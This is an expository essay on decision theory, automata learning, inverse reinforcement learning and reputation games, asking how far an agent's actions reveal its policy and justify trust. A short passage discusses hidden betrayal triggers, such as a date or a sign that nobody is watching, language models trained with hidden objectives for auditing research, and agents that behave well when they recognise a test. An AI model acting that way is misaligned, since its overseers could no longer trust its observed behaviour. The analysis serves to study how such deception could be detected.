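# Does an agent's behaviour reveal its source code or policy, and what follows for trust?

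## The claim that actions reveal the procedure behind them

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its decision procedure is whatever produces those choices. Other agents can seldom see this procedure, so when they decide whether to lend the agent money, hire it or do business with it, they look for signs of how it will act. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how much such signs reveal, and whether agents cooperate more or exploit one another more when they can see how the others make decisions.

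Nate Soares, who works on decision theory, made a strong version of the claim in a 2014 essay, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*. "We constantly leak information about how we make decisions," he wrote, and he added that other people constantly use this information. Information leaks, in this sense, when it reaches others without the agent choosing to send it. Soares concluded that the standard theory of rational choice, which he thinks cannot represent such leaks, goes wrong in ordinary life as well as in philosophers' puzzles.

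### What leaks, and by which route

An observer may learn only a single future choice, such as that a borrower will repay a loan on Friday. With more information, the observer may learn the borrower's policy, which is the full rule for how the borrower acts in every situation, including ones that never arise, such as the lender losing the only copy of the contract. The source code is more detailed still. It is the particular program (or, in a neural network, the set of numerical weights) that computes the policy. People have no literal source code; the nearest equivalent would be a complete description of a brain. The code determines the policy, and the policy determines what the borrower does on Friday. Inferring the policy from the choice, or the code from the policy, is much less certain, because many policies lead to the same choice on Friday and many programs compute the same policy.

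Observers also get the information in different ways. They can watch what the agent does, or they can use side channels, which are sources other than the chosen action, such as facial expression, hesitation, timing and style. If the agent is software, they can sometimes read the code.

Soares takes most of his examples from side channels. People form first impressions almost instantly, sometimes before the other person has spoken. They read posture, the cadence of a voice, and microexpressions, which are brief movements of the face that hardly anyone controls. The essay says less about actions, though it mentions reputation, the predictability of anyone who follows a routine, and the habit of getting to know people before hiring them or sharing a flat with them. Soares also recalls that at Google he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it a little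 differently to each, based on his model of what would appeal to that person. The essay therefore gives better support to the claim that people reveal how they decide than to the narrower claim that their actions reveal it, and a record of actions always fits more than one rule.

Soares also moves between two accounts of what others need to know. A companion essay, *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, calls a situation "Newcomblike" whenever another agent has some knowledge, even imperfect, of one's decision algorithm. In the later essay, others need only know about the coming decision, which is a far easier requirement to meet. A lender who knows only that the borrower will repay on Friday knows everything that matters for this loan but very little about the next one.

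### Two puzzles and a theory

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the payoffs temptation (for defecting alone), reward (for mutual cooperation), punishment (for mutual defection) and sucker (for cooperating alone), and they rank in that order from best to worst. Amounts of $3, $2, $1 and $0 will do:

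| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $2 each | You $0, other $3 |
| **You defect** | You $3, other $0 | $1 each |

Defecting earns a player one dollar more whatever the other does, yet two defectors each get half of what two cooperators get. In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The puzzle is harder if the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. Each player's cooperation is then good evidence that the other is cooperating too, although it doesn't cause the other to cooperate.

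Newcomb's problem has the same structure, but with one player and a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. Given what is already in the boxes, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, while most who take both leave with $1,000. With these payoffs, one-boxers do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. In *Prisoners'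 Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. Much as Soares later would, he used this point to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to matter, replying that Prisoners' Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life" (quoted in Woodward).

Causal decision theory recommends two boxes, and defection even against a twin. It ranks actions by what they would bring about and ignores what they are merely a sign of. In the formulation that Lewis gave in 1981, the expected utility of an action A is

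EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and A),

where each Kᵢ is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the present act, P is its probability and U is the value of doing A if it holds. The probabilities P(Kᵢ) do not change with the action under consideration. The rival view, evidential decision theory, replaces them with probabilities conditional on the action, so that taking one box counts as good news about what is inside it.

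Soares argues that causal decision theory goes wrong by keeping those probabilities fixed. If p is the chance that the opaque box is full, the theory's expected payoff is 1,000,000p for taking one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 for taking two, which is larger for every p. But p is high for agents whose procedure takes one box and low for agents whose procedure takes two, so using the same p for both choices misdescribes the situation. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Soares grants that some games are unfair in this way, such as one that pays everyone whose program presses the opposite button to yours. He denies that Newcomb's problem is one of them, because the predictor responds only to which boxes people take, and anyone can take just one box.

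### The job interview

Perfect predictors do not exist, so Soares worked through an everyday case. A candidate comes to a job interview looking either confident or shy, then acts either boldly or timidly. A candidate who looks confident gets the job, which is worth $100,000, however he acts. A candidate who looks shy does not get it, and if he acts boldly the interviewer laughs at him, which Soares values at minus $10.

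| | Looks confident | Looks shy |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts boldly** | $100,000 | −$10 |
| **Acts timidly** | $100,000 | $0 |

Suppose the interview has begun and the candidate cannot tell what impression he has made. If p is the probability that he looks confident, acting boldly is worth 100,000p − 10(1 − p) and acting timidly is worth 100,000p. Acting timidly is worth 10(1 − p) more, so a causal reasoner who has any doubt that he looks confident acts timidly.

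Soares then assumes that people who know they will be timid look shy, and that people who know they will be bold look confident. This rules out two of the four cells in the table, the timid candidate who looks confident and the bold candidate who looks shy. Bold candidates now get $100,000 and timid ones get nothing. A candidate who would reason his way to timidity, and who knows this about himself, already looks shy when he walks in.

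A weak leak would also be enough. If demeanour matches later conduct with probability q, a candidate set on boldness can expect 100,000q − 10(1 − q) and a candidate set on timidity 100,000(1 − q). Boldness has the higher expected payoff once q exceeds about 0.500025, barely better than chance, because the gain from a good first impression is so much larger than the penalty for being laughed at. If the penalty for misplaced boldness were larger, the leak would have to be more reliable.

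Soares concedes that a causal reasoner who foresees the interview would commit himself to boldness beforehand, but objects that keeping the commitment once inside the room takes some other kind of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can reply that it is rational to cultivate a disposition, or standing tendency, to take one box, even though the act itself is irrational when the moment comes. This disagreement about the act need not be settled here, because both sides agree on what matters for trust, which is that an agent benefits from having the right disposition when others can detect it in advance.

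### Why correlation is not enough

Soares wrote that the leaked knowledge need only correlate with what the person eventually does. When the essay appeared, a reader objected that this made his class of problems too broad, citing the smoking lesion, a standard example where the correlation exists but his conclusion still fails.

In one thought experiment, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion some people are born with causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. In Stern's version, "Big Tobacco's Dream", a common cause explains the whole correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Lighting a cigarette is bad news in such a world, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Quitting is still pointless, because it does not remove the lesion and the smoker loses something she enjoyed.

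The interview can take the same form, as another comment on the essay suggested. Suppose that some people have a lasting dread of being laughed at, which makes them both look shy and act timidly. Demeanour predicts conduct as well as it did before, but a shy-looking candidate who now resolves to be bold still looks shy and gets laughed at. The interviewer doesn't need to know which of the two accounts is true, since choosing candidates by their looks works equally well on either, but the candidate does. An observer can predict someone from a correlation alone, but the correlation gives the person observed no reason to change unless the signal would change too.

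Soares accepted the objection and added a condition in parentheses that the knowledge must correlate with the action in such a way that someone who was going to act differently "would have leaked different information". On the natural reading, this rules out the lesion, though a stubborn opponent could reason backwards from effect to cause and say that if the smoker had been going to abstain, she would probably have been born without the lesion. The reader avoided this problem by asking what would follow from a change in the disposition. Changing the smoker's disposition would not remove the lesion, whereas changing the resolve of Soares's candidate would change his face. Elsewhere in the essay, Soares still writes that correlation with the truth is enough to cause trouble for causal decision theory, which is too weak a condition by his own amended standard.

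Yudkowsky's definition in *Newcomblike decision problems* (2016) is broader than Soares's. It covers any case in which a choice correlates with the outcome by some path other than the act's direct physical consequences, including cases where people with different genes behave differently. These are the cases on which decision theories disagree. Soares's definition is more useful for questions of trust because it picks out the cases in which becoming trustworthy would make a person look trustworthy.

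No definition can settle how many real situations meet the condition. The interview meets it because Soares stipulated that demeanour follows the plan, and only experiments can establish whether real faces and voices do. His other example, from life, is harder to classify. He knows two unreliable people who cannot hold down jobs and blame bad luck. Each time, they believe that the untrustworthy act is the best one available, and they dismiss the alternative as being a sucker. Soares thinks that both would gain by becoming trustworthy, since neither can be unreliable while seeming reliable. One commenter on the essay gives a plausible account of such people, in which their values shape what they say, and so what others think of them, and separately shape what they do. One honest act would not alter what their acquaintances have already heard. A change of values would alter both their words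 and their actions, but Soares admits that people cannot suddenly become reliable. The commenter also explains why few people fake reliability. Keeping up a front is tiring and lying consistently takes a lot of thought, although some spies manage it for years. The surest method is to imagine oneself into the other set of values, which may end up changing one's own.

Briggs also disputes Soares's word "norm", arguing in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that realistic cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare, and that changing other parts of the problem description often resolves them. The two positions are fairly close, because Soares allows that in many leaky situations the leak affects the payoffs too little to matter, and that a sense of honour or a concern for reputation often changes the payoffs until causal reasoning gives the right answer anyway. Leaks could therefore be everywhere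 even if the cases that divide theorists are uncommon. The 2021 post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* treats the frequency of such cases as unimportant, provided that we can clearly understand what one would involve. That is reasonable for a theory of rational choice, but anyone deciding how far to rely on a stranger's manner needs to know how common such cases are.

### How much of a person a predictor has to know

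Soares later answered the doubt that people are too complicated to predict by distinguishing a person from the decision algorithm they apply to a given problem, which is much smaller. He imagined a predictor called Omicron that could never work out what picture somebody would draw if asked, but could easily tell whether the same person would take one box or two. The drawing depends on memories, mood and whatever happened that morning, while someone who has thought the problem through chooses between the boxes using a short piece of reasoning that many other people share.

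His second example was the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone, and anyone who hunts the stag alone catches nothing. Two players who recognise the game may each make the same short calculation and reach the same choice, even though neither controls the other or knows much about the other's life. The same two people would probably fail if they had to draw matching pictures.

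So a predictor needs only the small part of a policy that covers the problem at hand, not the rest of it or the source code. The size of that part varies from person to person. Soares noted that the choice of someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem depends on far more about him, including his temperament and the last argument he heard, so a predictor would have to know more about him. The predictor must also be right about which problem the person thinks he is facing. Someone who reliably defects in an abstract game for money may not see a favour to a neighbour as the same game, and a correct model of how he plays the game would then be little help in predicting how he treats the neighbour.

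## What can be inferred from actions alone

A lender who knows a borrower only from past loans has to judge him by a short list of choices. Bayes' rule shows how far each choice should move her opinion. If she thinks he is either a reliable agent or an opportunist, the odds that he is reliable change as follows:

odds after the action = odds before × P(action | reliable) / P(action | opportunist).

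The fraction, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, compares how often each type would act that way. The figures in this example are invented. A reliable agent cooperates 95 per cent of the time whatever the stakes, and the other 5 per cent allows for accidents and misunderstandings. An opportunist cooperates 80 per cent of the time when the stakes are low and 30 per cent when they are high.

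| What the borrower does | Reliable agent | Opportunist | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, low stakes | 95% | 80% | 1.19 |
| Defects, low stakes | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Cooperates, high stakes | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Defects, high stakes | 5% | 70% | 0.07 |

Ten low-stakes cooperations in a row raise even odds to about 5.6 to 1, a probability of about 85 per cent. One high-stakes cooperation shifts the odds almost as much as seven low-stakes ones, and one low-stakes defection cancels about eight low-stakes cooperations.

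A perfect mimic cooperates exactly as often as a reliable agent when little is at stake, and betrays when betrayal is profitable. The likelihood ratio for its low-stakes conduct is 1, so that conduct never changes the lender's opinion of whether it is reliable. This matters most for a large loan, where she should expect cooperation 62.5 per cent of the time if she starts at even odds that the borrower is reliable. After ten small loans are repaid, that rises to 85 per cent if the only alternative to a reliable agent is the opportunist in the table, but it stays at 62.5 per cent even after a thousand if the alternative is a perfect mimic.

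The calculation also assumes that the lender has the right types of borrower in mind and the right percentages for each. If she has never considered that someone might repay nine loans in order to default on the tenth, nine repayments will only make her more confident. The percentages for large loans are especially hard to estimate, because such loans are rare and she can observe one only by risking the money.

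### Testing a sealed machine

An observer who can choose the test situations should learn faster than one who waits for them to arise. In *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied a case that strongly favours the observer. An experimenter has a machine with a finite number of internal states, and its current state and the latest input symbol determine its next state. He feeds in symbols one at a time and reads the outputs, but he cannot look inside. Computer scientists now call this black-box access.

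Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines, because some other machine would have given the same outputs throughout the experiment and would act differently afterwards. One can build such a machine by adding a counter to the original that changes its behaviour once the experiment is over.

The experimenter can infer more if they know that the machine has at most n states. If two machines of that size behave differently at all, they do so on some input sequence of fewer than 2n symbols. We can show this by sorting the 2n states of the two machines into groups that no test of a given length can tell apart. Each time the tests get one symbol longer, either at least one group splits or no group will ever split again. There can be fewer than 2n splits, because 2n states form at most 2n groups. The necessary tests are therefore short, although there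 may be a great many of them.

Moore also distinguished experiments on one copy of a machine from experiments on several identical copies. With a single copy, a test may push the machine into a state it never leaves, and the experimenter then cannot find out what it would have done otherwise. Testers can usually restart or copy software, but they cannot do this with a person, who remembers the last test.

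Maler and Mens trace a line of research from Moore's paper to the work of the computer scientist Dana Angluin. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that a learner can reconstruct a finite machine's behaviour exactly if it can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks how the machine responds to a particular input sequence. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current model is correct for every input sequence and, if not, requests one on which the model fails.

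Angluin's algorithm, known as L*, keeps a table of input histories and follow-up tests. It treats two histories as leading to the same state as long as every follow-up test in the table gives the same result after both. A counterexample shows that the algorithm has merged histories that lead to different states, so its next model has at least one more state. The number of counterexamples therefore can't exceed the number of states. "L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata" (2016) explains that the running time is polynomial in the size of the smallest machine with the right behaviour and also depends on the length of the counterexamples. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that engineers now use the algorithm in designing and verifying systems.

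Nobody can answer an equivalence query about an unfamiliar agent, because that requires knowing what the agent would do in every situation. Testers can instead compare a model with the agent on random inputs, which gives a weaker guarantee. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares the two methods. If the model agrees with the agent on about 3,000 random inputs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand. That is good enough for many purposes, but if an agent betrays its partner very rarely, all of its betrayals could be among the inputs the model gets wrong.

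### One input in a million

Automata theorists call the worst case a combination lock. The agent receives a string of 20 bits, defects on exactly one string and cooperates on all the others. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings. A tester who knows nothing about the combination will need about half a million tests on average to find it, and about a million if unlucky. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help, because each cooperative response rules out only the string just tried.

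A lock like this needs only about 40 states to track how many bits have arrived and whether all of them have matched so far. Each additional bit adds two states and doubles the number of combinations to try. L* can still learn the lock in reasonable time, but only because whoever answers its equivalence query has to supply the combination as the counterexample.

If the tester initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have such a lock or to always cooperate, testing a thousand different strings without seeing a defection reduces the probability of a lock from 50 per cent to 49.98 per cent. After half a million such tests, the probability would still be about one in three.

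Outside the example, a trigger could be a date, a sum of money or a sign that nobody is watching. Researchers have trained language models with hidden objectives to see whether auditors can find them. The figure of a million applies to a tester with no idea where to look. Most betrayals have a motive, so a tester who starts with situations in which the agent would gain from betrayal should do much better. These situations are hard to make convincing, and an agent that recognises a test can treat it as one of the harmless inputs.

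### Same behaviour, different code

Even complete knowledge of a policy would not reveal the source code, because many programs compute the same policy. For example, adding an instruction that stores a number and never uses it changes a program but not its behaviour. Different finite machines can likewise behave identically. The standard method for finding the smallest machine with a given behaviour is to merge states that no test can tell apart. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes a history that traces this method to David Huffman in 1954 and Moore in 1956. L* learns this smallest machine, which may be simpler than the one that produced the behaviour.

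Knowing the code is still useful because it specifies the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations observers have never seen. Someone with the diagram of the 40-state lock could trace the path backwards from the defecting state and read off the combination in 20 steps.

Code does not settle everything, however. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can take any program whatever and correctly decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The argument for the property "defects on some input" is short:

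1. Assume that somebody has a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, defects.
3. The new program defects if and only if P finishes, so the checker can be used to find out whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows particular programs to be checked. For example, a checker can sometimes answer "don't know", or it can handle only finite machines, where it can trace every state. The theorem also covers only what a program does, so it doesn't apply to checking whether two programs have identical text, which is easy. An agent that wants others to trust its code can run a program that is simple to check.

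### Why goals are harder to infer than policies

People usually explain behaviour by goals. If the lender knew what the borrower wanted, she could work out what he would do in situations neither of them has met before. In computer science, the formal version of this task is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the agent values it.

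In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty as degeneracy: many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that wants nothing. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a sensible answer, but the preference comes from the researcher, not the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour would not remove the problem.

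All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, and people often aren't. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what follows if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour, biases included. Together these produce the policy, p(R) = π. They also assumed that the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

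Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will do. Consider a borrower who repays every loan:

| Account of the borrower | Value of repaying | Value of defaulting | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and sensible | 1 | 0 | Takes the option he values most | Repays |
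| Dishonest and perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option he values least | Repays |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the perverse account, even though nobody would take that account seriously. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together. Two changes of sign turn a program for the sensible account into one for the perverse account, so the two accounts are almost equally simple. An account on which the borrower wants nothing and repays out of habit is about as simple as any account can be.

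They also argued that a realistic account of a human would be longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to include every bias and its strength. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture with supporting evidence. The results on simplicity also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest.

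The same problem arises when a lender has to decide whether to trust a borrower who repaid small loans and then defaulted on a large one. He may have meant to be honest and given in to temptation, or he may have repaid the small loans only to get the large one. The lender could offer to put next month's repayment in an account he can't touch, expecting a weak-willed man to accept and a schemer to refuse. This is a good test, but it relies on assumptions about how weak-willed people and schemers plan, which she can't learn by observing the borrower. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions, because people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree.

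The result is most damaging for someone trying to help the borrower get what he wants. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function consistent with the borrower's behaviour under which the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss. A lender who only wants her money back is in a better position, because she needs to know only his policy. But she has seen only a small part of it, and she usually fills in the rest by guessing at his goals.

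### When the agent knows that others are learning

Unlike Moore's machine, a borrower who wants another loan may well change their behaviour because somebody is testing them. Economists study this with models of reputation, in which some players are unsure of another player's type, and that player knows they are unsure.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, considered two players playing the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. If each is certain that the other is rational and self-interested, they defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so cooperating in the round before gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In experiments, though, people often cooperate for many rounds.

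A small doubt is enough to explain this. Call the players Row and Column, and let Column think that there is a probability δ that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. If a rational Row defects while Column is cooperating, he gives himself away, and both players defect from then on. By acting like a tit-for-tat player he keeps the cooperation going. Scale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, with a for defecting alone and b for cooperating alone. Kreps and colleagues proved that a rational Row will certainly imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than

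(2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, a is 2 and b is −1, so a doubt of one in ten gives 82 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Column would learn nothing about Row's type from more than 900 rounds of good behaviour. Row is a perfect mimic for all of that time, and each cooperative move has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

The formula overstates how early defection starts. In one case that the paper works out, a related bound allows for defection in the last ten rounds, when it should occur only in the last. The result also depends on what the players are uncertain about. If they are uncertain only about how much one of them gains from each round, and each knows that the other prefers to defect, they defect throughout.

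The cooperation can also occur without anyone being fooled. In a variant of the model, Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps up the act, and Column pretends to believe it because he profits too. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the original model on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

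Row eventually defects because the end of the game is in sight. A firm that expects to trade for many years has more reason to keep its good name. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, illustrates this with a firm that chooses how much effort to make while each customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product:

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
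| **Firm makes low effort** | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

Low effort earns the firm 1 more whatever the customer buys, so in a single meeting the firm makes low effort, the customer buys the cheap product and each gets 1. Repetition alone does not guarantee anything better, since the same thing could happen every time. The result changes if customers believe there is some chance, however small, that the firm is of a committed type that always makes high effort. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved that a sufficiently patient firm must then earn, in every equilibrium, close to the 2 it would get if it could publicly bind itself to its best policy.

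A customer buys the cheap product only if he thinks that high effort is no more than 50 per cent likely. If the firm then chooses high effort, Bayes' rule implies that the probability that it is the committed type, which always chooses high effort, at least doubles. Six doublings raise this probability from 1 per cent to 64 per cent, after which every customer buys the expensive product. A firm that always chooses high effort therefore sells the cheap product in at most six periods. If it values next period's profit at 99 per cent of this period's, its average payoff is at least 1.88. An ordinary firm can copy this behaviour, so its average payoff must be at least 1.88 in every equilibrium.

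The theorem assumes a long-lived and very patient firm, a series of customers who each buy once, and a record of the firm's past conduct that every customer can see. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the result has to change when the players do not move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same to an observer. For example, if nobody buys a meal, customers can't find out how good it would have been. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the firm must expect, with high probability, to go on playing for a very long time. The bound can fail when the relationship may end early, for example when a restaurant's customers give up after two visits.

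The bound applies to what the firm earns, and customers may never learn what kind of firm they are dealing with. Mailath gives an equilibrium in which an ordinary firm exerts high effort in every period because one lapse would ruin it. Once customers have ruled out a firm that never makes an effort, they learn nothing more from further good service, but they have little reason to mind as long as it continues.

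Customers usually see results rather than effort, and this changes the long-run outcome. Results are an imperfect sign of effort, since a careful kitchen sometimes serves a bad meal and a careless one a good meal. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that in this case, if the firm is in fact ordinary, the probability customers assign to its being the committed type almost surely falls to zero in the long run.

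A firm can gradually lose its reputation for always making an effort. Suppose one meal in ten is bad when the kitchen makes an effort and four in ten are bad when it doesn't, and customers expect even an ordinary firm to slack off on only one evening in a hundred. They would then expect bad meals 10.3 per cent of the time from an ordinary firm and 10 per cent of the time from a committed one, which always makes an effort. One bad meal therefore lowers the odds that the firm is committed by only about 3 per cent. Because slacking off for an evening does so little harm to its reputation, an ordinary firm does it more often than customers expected, and over many evenings they can detect the extra bad meals in its record.

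The proof assumes, for contradiction, that customers remain uncertain forever about whether the firm is ordinary or committed. The results from the two kinds of firm must then have become indistinguishable, or the record would have shown customers which kind they faced. Customers must therefore expect high effort from both, so they buy the expensive product. But if customers buy it whatever happened last night, an ordinary firm does best to make low effort, and its results would then differ from a committed firm's.

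Cripps and colleagues needed several assumptions for this. Every result must be possible whatever the firm does, so that no single bad meal proves anything, but a long run of results must reveal how often the firm makes an effort. Customers must have only one best response to the committed type's behaviour. That behaviour must also be one an ordinary firm would not choose in a single meeting, because a reputation for doing what is in one's interest anyway can last for ever.

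Exact observation can thus protect a mimic, because the fear of immediate exposure keeps it from ever slipping, and observers learn nothing. When observation is noisy, a small lapse carries little risk of exposure, so the mimic sometimes lapses, and the lapses add up to evidence. Customers get that evidence only by being served bad meals, and it may take a long time to accumulate. Fudenberg and Levine took a fixed initial doubt and considered ever more patient firms, whereas Cripps and colleagues took a fixed degree of patience and studied what happens as the game continues. Both results can hold in the same market, with a patient firm profiting from its reputation for years before customers work out what it is.

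The decline also depends on the firm's type never changing. If a restaurant can change hands without customers noticing, they can never be sure that the present owner is the one they had learned about, so a good reputation can keep some of its value. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations should include some source of new uncertainty like this.

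## Cooperation between people whose dispositions are partly visible

In models of reputation, people behave well because others will see their record and deal with them again, so a self-interested player defects in the last round. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even people who care only about their own payoffs can do better by keeping their agreements when they meet only once, if others can partly see what sort of people they are.

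### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that is best for him given what he expects others to do, so he defects in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A conditional cooperator, whom Gauthier called a constrained maximiser, keeps a fair and mutually beneficial agreement if she expects the other person to keep it too. With anyone else she acts like a straightforward maximiser. She would cooperate even in the last round of a repeated game if she thought her partner shared her disposition, so she is not just protecting her reputation.

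Gauthier began with transparent people, whose dispositions everyone can see. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993), describes him as setting two arguments about them against each other, one for maximising and one for conditional cooperation. Suppose being exploited is worth 0, mutual defection u′, mutual cooperation u″ and exploiting someone else 1. If other people cooperate with probability c, a maximiser expects c + (1 − c)u′. A conditional cooperator expects cu″ + (1 − c)u′, which is less, so the maximiser seems to do better.

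Gauthier rejected this argument because it uses the same c for both dispositions. People who can see that someone is a maximiser will not cooperate with him, so he gets only u′. Using the same c resembles the mistake Soares found in causal reasoning about the job interview. Here, though, causal theorists can accept the correction, because a visible disposition causes others to respond to it.

Real people are neither transparent nor opaque. Gauthier called them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong. He described this with two probabilities:

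- p is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate. If they fail to, both defect.
- q is the chance that a conditional cooperator takes a maximiser for one of her own kind and cooperates while he defects.

Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and suppose that people meet at random. Anyone can get u′ by defecting against everyone. Compared with that, a conditional cooperator gains u″ − u′ whenever she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u′ whenever a maximiser fools her. Her expected payoff is

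u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever he fools a cooperator, so he expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The cooperator's payoff is larger if rp(u″ − u′) exceeds rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The first term on the right compares what a maximiser gains by exploiting a cooperator with what two cooperators gain by working together. The second reflects what cooperators lose to maximisers and shrinks as maximisers become rarer.

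Dividing the dollar payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma by three gives u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3, and the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half the population are conditional cooperators (r = 1/2), they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled.

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed | If p is 80%, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 38% |
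| 50% | 3 | 27% |
| 10% | 11 | 7% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.8% |

If people were opaque, cooperators would be at least as likely to cooperate with a maximiser as to achieve mutual cooperation with each other, so p/q could not be more than 1. Cooperators need p/q to be more than 1 to do better than maximisers, so opaque cooperators always do worse. With moderately good judgement, the outcome depends on how many cooperators there already are. If p/q is 4, they do better than maximisers only when they make up more than a third of the population. If people copy whoever is doing well, cooperators will spread when they start above that share and die out when they start below it. A handful of cooperators could spread only if they were excellent judges of character or mostly met each other.

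The formula leaves out the possibility that only one of two conditional cooperators recognises the other. If Anna recognises Ben as a cooperator but Ben does not recognise Anna, she cooperates and he defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for such accidental exploitation and by discussing what values the measures of translucency can take. With the payoffs used here, these accidents do not hurt cooperators on average, because Ben gets 1 and Anna gets 0, while mutual defection would have given them a total of 2/3. The limits on the measures of translucency, p and q, matter more because the two are linked. A cooperator who becomes more suspicious is fooled less often but also turns away more honest partners.

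Franssen argues that even the improved model does not show that constrained maximisation is a rational strategic choice. It can be read as applying only to a single actor who enters a population of rule-followers. The derivation fits this reading, because it determines what one newcomer should do when r is fixed. If everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, r depends on their choices. So Gauthier's condition can justify honesty for someone joining an honest community, but it cannot explain how the community became honest.

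The reasoning also favours a less scrupulous disposition than the one Gauthier recommended. Suppose some people cooperate with everybody. Someone who exploited them, but cooperated with those who would otherwise refuse to cooperate with her, would earn more than Gauthier's conditional cooperator. Gauthier's argument therefore supports being trustworthy only towards people who can detect this and would respond to it, which is a narrower virtue than honesty.

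### Emotions that are costly to fake

Gauthier said little about how someone acquires such a disposition or how it becomes visible. The economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions both create the disposition and reveal it. Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but where trust matters it can be a great advantage to be known as someone who blushes. In his model, people's tastes develop according to how well they help with problems that require committing to actions they will later find unattractive.

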